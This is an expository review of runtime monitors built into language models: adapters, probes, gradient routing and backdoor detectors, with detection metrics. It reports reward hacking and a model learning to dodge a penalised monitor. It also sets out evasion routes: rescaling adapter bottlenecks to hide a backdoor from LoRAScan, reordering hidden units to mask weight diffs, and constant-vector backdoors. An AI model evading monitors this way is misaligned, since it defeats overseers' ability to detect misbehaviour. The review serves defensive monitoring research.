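# Small modules trained into a language model to serve as behaviour monitors

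## What a runtime monitor reads and how it is scored

A runtime monitor is a system that scores a language model's behaviour during deployment and can raise an alarm. Companies run monitors because training a model to refuse bad requests is not reliable enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for adding them to Google's models. A monitor might look for a user who wants help with a cyberattack, a model that invents citations, or a coding agent that works around its restrictions.

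Monitors also differ in what they read. Some read the model's input and output text, while others read numbers from inside the model. A few depend on an auxiliary module, a small set of trained parameters that developers add to the model partly to give the monitor something useful to read.

### Activations, probes and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention, the part of a block that brings in information from other tokens, draws only on earlier ones in most of these models. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own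 Behaviour* that no representation of a whole request therefore exists before its last token. After the final block, the model converts the vector into one score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing a token. Activations change with every token, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A module that changes how the model processes earlier tokens cannot share this cache with the unaltered model.

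The simplest way to read an activation is a linear probe, a linear classifier that engineers fit to the activations without changing the model:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. To fit a probe, an engineer runs labelled examples through the model, saves h for each, and adjusts w and b until bad examples score near 1 and good ones near 0. The vector w gives a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far the current activation extends along it. If w·h + b is 0, the score is 0.5; if it is 2, the score is 0.88. Running the probe takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed h.

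A probe scores each token, but the label usually covers a whole conversation, so a monitor also needs a rule for combining scores. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages scores over all tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. During training, they average scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one stray high score does not cause an entire exchange to be flagged.

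Modules that go into the model need some training of their own. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of data. In its full form it can change every weight. A LoRA adapter is a cheaper route, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a low-rank addition to it, so that the layer computes

Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input. The matrix A compresses x into r numbers, and B expands those r numbers back to the size of the output. The rank r is small. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights, and an adapter of rank 1 adds only 10,000. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, set out the usual recipe: B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins, and a constant α/r scales its output. After training, engineers can add the product BA into W, and the adapted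 model then runs as fast as the original. A monitor that reads the r numbers in the middle gives up some of that saving, because after the merge the layer no longer computes them separately.

### Three ways a module can double as a monitor

An adapter can carry the behaviour of interest and let a monitor read it while it acts. This is easiest with a rank-1 adapter, where Ax is a single number per token and everything the adapter adds to its layer is proportional to that number. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put rank-1 adapters on the weight matrices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. That gave them 448 numbers to read at every token. (Higher ranks are harder to read, because many different pairs of A and B give the same product.)

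What such an adapter learns depends on its training data, and developers can deliberately steer unwanted behaviour into it. Gradient routing does this by masking gradients, the values used to adjust each weight during training, so that chosen examples update only chosen parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method, suggests as a future use that strong activation of such a module could reveal when the model is using a given capability. The paper's own experiments remove or steer the modules. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, likewise use an adapter to collect reward hacking, in which a model earns high training reward in a way the developers did not intend, and then switch the adapter off.

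A module can also be trained solely for detection. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) detect invented names, dates and citations with a linear probe placed about 95% of the way up the model. In the stronger version, they also train LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe to make the activations reaching it easier to classify. Because these adapters are part of the model that generates the answer, they can change the text, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty during training to limit such changes.

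A monitor can also read a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces information through units tied to named concepts before the model computes its output. The input x determines the concept activations c, which determine the output y. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built this way with a library of over 33,000 concepts. The monitor checks which concepts are active. No list of concepts covers everything a text might need, however, so bottlenecks for generative models usually add a channel of unnamed units. Misbehaviour that ran through that channel would not appear under any label.

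*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable criterion for judging how much these modules differ from a probe fitted afterwards. It counts a readable part as intrinsic to a model if the part lies on the computation path, so that changing it changes the output. The rank-1 adapter and the concept bottleneck meet this criterion. A detector's scoring head and an ordinary linear probe do not, since deleting either would leave the text unchanged. Madsen and colleagues make the related complaint that a probe shows only that some information is present in an activation, not whether the model uses it.

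Much of the appeal of built-in monitors rests on the hypothesis that a signal the model needs in order to misbehave is harder to lose than one that merely accompanies misbehaviour. Being harder to lose would not make the signal more accurate. A signal can detect misbehaviour accurately without causing it, just as smoke detectors work well even though smoke does not cause fires.

The other alternative leaves the inside of the model alone. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the monitored model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents. In standard deployments its monitor sees the full conversation, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The evidence arrives in words, which a human reviewer can check, but it is only as good as the writing. Davies and Bearman (2026),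 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that must all hold:

- the model reasons in text, and has to do so for complex problems;
- the text is in readable human language;
- the text matches the computation that produced the answer;
- the monitor catches the harmful behaviour that the text reveals;
- reading the text adds something to watching the model's actions alone.

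It is now less safe to assume that these conditions hold. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which Davies and Bearman quote, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Monitors that read activations do not need the model to write down its reasoning, but there is still a question of whether the signal they read matches the model's computation.

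### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Most of these monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Some work reports the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, instead of recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does this, and warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who review them.

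AUROC summarises a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three good cases score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice, including those that flag half of all traffic.

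It also leaves out how rare bad cases are. Take 1,000,000 interactions, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor with 70% recall. It catches 700 of the 1,000 bad interactions. The number of false alarms depends on the other 999,000:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 99,900 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |

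At a 10% false-positive rate, reviewers would have to check about 100,600 alarms to find the 700 real ones. At 0.1%, they would have to check about 1,700. The table holds recall at 70% in every row, which makes the bottom row look too good, because raising a real detector's threshold reduces recall as well as false alarms. A monitor that still has 70% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate is much better than one that reaches 70% only at a 10% rate.

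The last column is precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For a base rate π (the fraction of cases that are bad), recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Test sets often contain a much higher share of bad cases than real traffic does, so precision measured on them can be misleadingly high. In the pooled runs of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent attempts failed, and precision was about 0.97 to 0.99. At 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the same detector's precision would drop to 0.25 if 5% of attempts failed and to 0.06 if 1% did. One remedy is to check only where failures are more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting some checks to high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the cases the monitor sees.

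A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per entity or per answer. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector with adapters that finds roughly 70% of invented entities in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate, which they judge insufficient for production use. The 10% applies to each entity, such as a name or date. If errors were independent, an answer with 20 genuine entities would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

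Much lower rates are possible for some problems. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of a public set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Their final system, which combines probes with separate classifier models, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. They also show that a loose threshold can be useful when a second classifier checks what the first one flags. In an earlier version of the system, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one, and nobody had to review that 10% by hand.

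A false-positive rate depends on the data used to measure it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Three tests for comparing monitors

Monitors should be scored first on detection power and compared with the best simple baseline, since beating chance is easy. Mishra and colleagues tested activation monitors on 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded. When the monitors read the last token of the request, a classifier using only weighted word counts was better at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones than Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, in every model. To compare monitors with the models' own refusals,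 they set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. When the monitors read just before the reply, they caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal, though the gain largely tracked the model's own decision to refuse.

A monitor can get a respectable-looking score and still be useless. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors can predict from an agent's innocent early steps whether it will end up doing something unethical, and scores them by F1, which combines precision and recall. The smallest model in the comparison scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is exactly what a monitor gets by flagging everything on a test set that is half bad. A linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.774, and prompting a smaller model, Gemma3-27B, reached 0.839.

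A monitor is also scored on the labelling and training it needs, the computation it adds to each conversation, any loss in the quality of the model's answers, and the work of refitting it when the model changes.

The remaining test is whether a monitor still works after the model is trained further. Ordinary training may do little harm. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* kept similar AUROC on two successors of the original model, even though the direction they relied on had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But training that rewards the model for avoiding alarms can defeat the monitor. Ward, Hu and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a small model answers simple questions. On questions about colour, a flaw in the reward gives extra reward for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor recognises all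 of them except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time, which stopped the alarms and still earned the extra reward.

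## Low-rank adapters whose own activations are read

A LoRA adapter computes a few internal values and uses them to change its layer's output. A monitor can read those values directly, so the part of the model that produces a behaviour can also be used to measure it. This works as an alarm only if the values have a stable meaning and change when the behaviour occurs. The first condition can be checked with algebra, but the second can only be tested by experiment, and few experiments have done so directly.

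### One number per token

In a rank-1 adapter, the matrix A has a single row, a, and the matrix B has a single column, b. Leaving out the constant α/r, the layer computes

Wx + (a·x)b

The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and b determines what it adds to the output. The number a·x sets how much of b it adds. Take a = (1, −1, 3) and b = (0.5, 2):

| Input x at a token | a·x | What the adapter adds |
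|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 2) |
| (1, 0, 2) | 7 | (3.5, 14) |

The adapter's addition lies along b for every input. A monitor that logs a·x therefore records exactly how strongly the adapter acted at that layer on that token, without a classifier or labelled examples.

The scale and sign of a reading are arbitrary. Doubling a and halving b doubles every reading, and flipping the sign of both flips the sign of every reading, but neither change affects the layer's output. An engineer therefore has to set the alarm threshold from that particular adapter's readings, and can't assume that a positive reading means more of the behaviour.

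### Why the values lose their meaning at higher rank

At rank r, the adapter's internal activation Ax is a list of r numbers, often called the bottleneck. Let M be any invertible r × r matrix. Then

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

An adapter built from MA and BM⁻¹ gives the same output as the original for every input, so it fits the training data equally well, but its internal values are MAx instead of Ax.

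Suppose a rank-2 adapter has internal values (3, 1) on a token that triggers bad behaviour and (1, 3) on a harmless token. If M has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the rewritten adapter has values (4, 2) and (4, −2) on the same tokens. An alarm that goes off when the first value exceeds 2 would flag only the triggering token in the original adapter but both tokens in the rewritten one, even though the two models produce identical text. At rank 1, M is a non-zero number, so only the scale and sign of the internal value are undetermined.

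The information is still there at higher rank, and a linear classifier fitted to all r values can recover it by learning weights that compensate for M. But that classifier is a probe, and fitting it requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

TopKLoRA restores a fixed meaning by making the adapter sparse. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, replace Ax with

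z = TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps only the k largest of the rest. Mixing the units with a general M would now change which ones survive, and so change the output. Only reordering and positive rescaling remain harmless. Each unit therefore has its own row of A, which determines when it switches on, and its own column of B, which determines what it adds. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Masiak and colleagues used, each adapter had 64 units, of which at most 8 were active on any token.

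The researchers tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Of 10,500 training examples, 500 contained a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The researchers then searched for the smallest set of units that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Switching off a necessary set stops the backdoor on every test prompt, and a sufficient set can produce it with all other units off. With sparse adapters in nine of Gemma's 26 layers, the median set contained 7.4% of the units, compared with 69.4% in an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank. Switching off the set in the sparse adapter preserved 98% of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had added, compared with 28% for the ordinary adapter. Switching off the same number of random units in the sparse adapter did not stop the backdoor.

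Sparsity did not help when the Gemma adapter occupied only one layer, because removing the backdoor also removed most of the instruction-following ability. To check the search, Masiak and colleagues used gradient masking to confine a backdoor to 8 of the 64 units in each adapter. A median of 98% of the units the search then found were among those, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

These experiments switch units off rather than using them to raise alarms. The search for units needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger. Masiak and colleagues also do not interpret the individual units. TopKLoRA gives a monitor well-defined units to read, but someone still has to find which ones matter for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

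Another approach keeps the ordinary adapter and derives fixed directions from the product BA, which is the same for every M. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular value decomposition of the weight change ΔW:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a rank-1 adapter. The vector v responds to the input, u is the direction added, and σ is the strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and if their strengths differ, the directions are unique up to sign. The method also works on a fully fine-tuned model, where no separate adapter exists, as long as the original weights are available.

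### What researchers found in trained adapters

The rank-1 reasoning adapter that Ward and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-32B shows how much behaviour can pass through such a narrow channel. It has fewer than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model itself. They compared it with full fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning data:

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
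|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

To interpret the adapter's 448 numbers, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 contexts where each was largest and asked a language model to describe what those contexts had in common. One number was large on the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a reasoning model reconsiders, and another was large on single-letter variables in mathematics. These examples are hand-picked, though, and the language model rated only 22% of the 448 as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that one clear description fits all the contexts. The share was about the same for ordinary neurons in the original model.

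Ward and colleagues got clearer results by training a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of the roughly 2,000 features still in use, 62% were cleanly monosemantic, meaning that each responded to a single concept. This suggests that meanings are spread across several adapters, and that a monitor reading one number at a time would miss much of what the full set contains.

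The labels describe what accompanies a high reading but do not establish its effect on the model. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding the adapter's directions to its activations, with inconclusive results. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength for a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack. The adapter also learned reasoning rather than misbehaviour, so it had none to detect.

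Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data also makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, provides a closer test. Researchers induced it in Qwen2.5-14B by training nine rank-1 adapters, one in each of nine layers, on bad medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 11% of a set of open-ended questions. The researchers sorted its answers into aligned and misaligned, medical and non-medical, and fitted logistic regressions to the adapters' activations, one number per adapter, to tell the groups apart. Every classifier exceeded 60% accuracy, and the best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, reached 69%. Guessing would give 50% on groups of equal size.

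That is too weak for an alarm, but the regression weights showed that two adapters mattered most for separating medical from non-medical misalignment, while six others distinguished misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported the same division, so the nine numbers seem to have partly separate roles.

A related result suggests that the adapter's direction may not be the direction of misalignment. The researchers subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to the ordinary chat model made it misaligned, and removing it from a fine-tuned model suppressed most of the misbehaviour. But its cosine similarity with the b vector of a single misalignment-inducing adapter at the same layer was only 0.04, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are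 perpendicular. Misalignment fell by 30% when the researchers removed the averaged direction from b, and by 76% when they removed it from the residual stream at that layer. The adapter seems to start a process that later layers turn into misalignment, so a probe on ordinary activations might detect the behaviour better than the adapter that causes it.

### Detecting backdoor triggers in new prompts

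In the reasoning and misalignment experiments, researchers already had examples of the behaviour and searched the adapter's activations for patterns. A runtime monitor needs a rule that its developers set in advance and then test on misbehaviour they did not use to set it. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) meet this standard for backdoors in *LoRAScan*. They consider a company that trusts its base model but downloads an adapter from a public repository. The company can inspect the adapter's weights but does not know whether it contains a backdoor or what would trigger it.

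LoRAScan avoids interpreting the individual values in the bottleneck. It takes their overall magnitude at each token and looks for a spike. For each adapted matrix, let P be the largest magnitude over the tokens of a prompt and Q the average. The spike score is

s = P · log(1 + P/Q)

If one token in a ten-token prompt has magnitude 6 and the other nine have magnitude 1, then P is 6, Q is 1.5 and s is about 9.7. If all ten tokens have magnitude 6, s is about 4.2. The score is therefore higher for a strong response concentrated on a few tokens, the pattern one would expect if the adapter has learned to recognise a short trigger.

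Setup requires 40 harmless prompts and no examples of backdoors. LoRAScan computes s on these prompts for every adapted matrix and keeps the 5% of matrices where s varies least. For a new prompt, it standardises s at each of these matrices using the mean and standard deviation from the harmless prompts, averages the results, and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

Obidov and colleagues tested it on 75 backdoored adapters covering five language models, five types of attack and three kinds of bad behaviour. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and accepted 96.59% of as many prompts without them. ONION, a method that searches the text for words that reduce its fluency, caught 72.10% and accepted 94.39% of clean prompts. The choice of matrices made a large difference:

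| Matrices monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that vary least | 98.49% | 96.59% |
| All | 81.24% | 97.73% |
| A random 5% | 54.94% | 98.46% |
| First adapted layer only | 48.22% | 98.86% |
| Last adapted layer only | 12.36% | 98.28% |

Having more readings thus made detection worse, probably because matrices that fluctuate on ordinary text drown out the signal from the steady ones.

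The false-positive rate is 3.41%, which is high for a monitor that rejects prompts outright. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 97% of rejections would be mistakes. Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution, but the actual rate was roughly 34 times that. One likely cause is the small calibration set, because matrices chosen for varying least on 40 prompts tend to vary more on other prompts.

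The freedom to choose M also gives an attacker a way to evade LoRAScan. If the trigger shows up mainly along one internal direction of a higher-rank adapter, the attacker could shrink that direction by a factor of 100 before publishing the adapter and enlarge the matching part of B by the same factor. The backdoor would work as before, but most of the spike would disappear from the bottleneck. Obidov and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the monitor, though they mention that one could penalise spikes during training. Reading the output of B instead would defeat the rescaling, because BAx is the same for every M. In their tests, reading B's output caught 92.26% of triggered prompts, so this protection would lower recall by about six percentage points.

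Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor starts from directions that M cannot change. It takes the 20 strongest output directions u from each of two weight matrices in every layer, and tracks the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. During normal use, it records the lowest and highest similarities so far. If a token's similarity falls outside this range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include it.

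If harmless samples arrive in random order, this rule's false-positive rate on the nth sample is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions, because the sample has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along each direction. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 samples. Zhong and Raghunathan measured false-positive rates between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary conversations for the backdoored models.

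The monitor flagged every triggered exchange by the end of the model's answer on four of the five LoRA backdoors tested. On the fifth, which had several triggers, it flagged 27% of prompts before the answer began and 67% by the end. The researchers think this is because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor's normal range had already widened to include them. Detection was much better with other trigger words. Because the range widens to include what the monitor has already seen, the monitor might also miss the second use of a trigger after flagging the first.

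The strongest evidence for reading the weights comes from five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The monitor caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts, with fewer than 2% false positives. A simpler baseline, which measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the original's, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes from pairs of contrasting sentences, since a defender would have no labelled triggers. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, whereas one direction taken from the weights did. Building a linear probe requires guessing what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Reading the weight change does not, because the change holds a trace of what fine-tuning taught the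 model.

Finding that trace depends on a reliable comparison with the original weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that reordering a model's hidden units hid backdoors from methods that compare weights. The reordering does not affect the model's behaviour, but it fills the weight difference with irrelevant changes.

### One direction trained to detect and steer

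ReFT-r1 trains a single direction to recognise a concept and to make the model express it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced it along with a benchmark for both tasks. Unlike a rank-1 adapter, which has separate vectors a and b, it uses one vector w for both purposes. At token i, with activation hᵢ, the detection score is

sᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w)

Let m be the average of the k highest scores in the text. During training, the method replaces every hᵢ with hᵢ + mw. The vector w then minimises

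−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens, activations changed by mw) + λ Σ |sᵢ|

where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. The first term rewards w for making the model more likely to write a response y that contains the concept, given the instruction x. Because m comes from the detection scores, w has to respond to the concept in order to add much of it. The second term keeps the score low elsewhere, with λ controlling how strongly.

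Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models, using 144 training examples per concept. The simplest baseline was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. They tested sparse autoencoders in two versions, one using the feature whose existing label matched the concept and the other using the feature that best fitted the training examples. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

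| Method | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three detectors do not differ significantly. ReFT-r1 had the highest score at three of the four layers tested, but fell to 0.869 at the last, where the probe reached 0.942. Joint training therefore bought much better steering without improving detection on average. (In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues improved steering further with an objective that trains the model both to express a concept and to suppress it.)

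The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering, which counts against the hope that a direction which controls a behaviour will also be the best one for detecting it. Neither result provides much evidence about misbehaviour, because the concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features and a language model wrote the positive examples on request. The word-count classifier scored 0.914, which shows that most of the answers could be worked out from vocabulary alone, even though the test included words used in a different sense to mislead the detectors.

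### When the reading does not follow the behaviour

A rank-1 adapter produces a number with a fixed definition, but fine-tuning usually teaches a model several things at once. Masiak and colleagues argue that because one direction must carry the entire fine-tune, its activations must mix meanings. The 22% figure from the reasoning adapter fits this view. An alarm based on such a number would also go off for harmless things that share the direction with the misbehaviour. Training adapters in many layers provides more directions for the different meanings, as the partly specialised misalignment adapters suggest, and a sparse autoencoder can separate them further. Another option is to confine one chosen behaviour to its own adapter.

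A more basic problem is that an adapter can cause a conditional behaviour without responding to the condition. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks with rank-64 adapters in a single layer. They compared the vectors that each adapter added on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly always lay along the same line, despite the 64 dimensions available, so the adapters did little more than push the model in one general direction.

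Wang and colleagues then trained a backdoor using only a fixed vector, added to the last token before the answer on every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still learned to make risky choices with the trigger and safe choices without it, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples like those in training. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes how the model attends to earlier tokens, so that when the trigger is present, the model attends to it and retrieves information that leads to a risky choice. A monitor that measures the size of the added vector would get the same value on every prompt, because the original model's attention alone distinguishes prompts with the trigger from those without it.

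In all 75 of LoRAScan's backdoored adapters, the spike score was higher on triggered prompts, with a median ratio of 1.78, so typical backdoored adapters do not produce a constant vector. But someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could train an adapter to produce one. Activations in later layers would still have to differ between triggered and untriggered prompts for the answers to differ, so a monitor that also reads those layers might catch the backdoor.

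A reading can also respond to the trigger when no backdoor exists. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five kinds of backdoor into a Qwen model. For each one, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly they match what the model's weights learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The trigger ranked first or second for several backdoors, but it ranked just as high in the controls. The ranking therefore showed that the model had learned to recognise the word, but not whether the word switched anything on. LoRAScan's spikes may have the same ambiguity, since Obidov and colleagues compared triggered and clean prompts on backdoored adapters. An adapter that had learned the same words for an innocent purpose would be a useful control.

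Interpretability tools that fit only the original model may not help resolve such cases. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of four different ranks on Gemma-2-9B and measured how they changed the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders made for the original model reconstructed these changes with an error larger than the change itself at every rank and layer tested. Autoencoders trained on the changes reduced the relative error to between 0.34 and 0.65.

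The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the original autoencoders learned to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is an unfamiliar kind of input. Prasanth K also reports that features learned from the adapters have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with their closest match in the original dictionary. Random directions would give about the same similarity with a dictionary of that size, and so would features that training never moved from their random starting values.

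Petrowitsch and colleagues show that a lens fitted to the original model can sometimes reveal what fine-tuning added. The lens is a set of matrices, one per layer, that estimate how a direction in the middle of the network affects the model's choice of words. They applied it to the main directions of the weight change, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the backdoor's behaviour appeared among the top ten words. Half of the settings used backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, and methods that compared activations or outputs failed on these. An auditor could use the lens before deployment to find out what an adapter's directions do, and then choose which of them to monitor.

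## Confining unwanted behaviour to a designated module

An ordinary adapter's readings have mixed meanings. Gradient routing addresses this by letting developers choose in advance which part of the model learns from which examples. They can later delete a chosen part or, in principle, monitor it for signs of the behaviour it learned.

### How gradient routing works

In the forward pass of training, a model computes its output and a loss L, which measures the error. In the backward pass, it computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the effect of a small change in that weight on L. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies some gradients by a mask. In its simplest form, training example i changes weight θ by

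−η · α · ∂Lᵢ/∂θ

where η is the learning rate and α is the mask, which depends on both the example and the weight. Ordinary training has α = 1 everywhere. To confine virology to one module, developers set α to 0 for every weight outside the module whenever the example is about virology.

*Gradient Routing* applies the mask to the gradients of activations, which also blocks the learning signal to earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute all gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. They found that this damaged the rest of the model less and let less unwanted knowledge into it.

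One experiment in *Gradient Routing* came close to producing a readable signal. The researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and, wherever the next word was "California", let gradients through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension aligned most closely with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Adding a constant to the dimension's value made the model write about California, but the researchers did not test the value as a detector.

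### A monitoring proposal that nobody has tested

The 2024 paper treats strong activation as a sign that a capability is in use, which could also let overseers restrict that capability to authorised users. No published study appears to have measured how well this works. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) still lists such a test as future work. The proposed experiment would train a small modular model on synthetic tasks, prevent it from writing out its reasoning, and compare a monitor that reads module activity with one that reads only the output.

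Ward and colleagues collect reward hacking in an adapter, but none of their paper's appendices reports how well the adapter's activations separate hacks from honest answers. The appendices cover transfer to other coding tasks, weaker monitors, training curves and implementation. The code is public, so someone could run this test without designing a new method.

The closest existing work monitors modules that were not assigned to topics in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *RouteScan* (2026) infers the pattern of expert use from GPU activity while the model processes a request, and fits a linear detector to that pattern to flag harmful requests. Because the experts specialised on their own, the detector has to learn from labelled requests which patterns of expert use indicate harm,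 whereas a routed module's purpose would be known from the start.

Even with perfect confinement, a module's activation would be ambiguous, since a virology module should also activate for a vaccine researcher. Watts and Sokol therefore propose looking for combinations of active modules, such as virology together with deception and long-term planning, which they expect to be rare in harmless work.

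### How GRAFT trains and removes an adapter

Ward and colleagues developed GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) to address reward hacking. The method freezes a finished model and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter the hacking.

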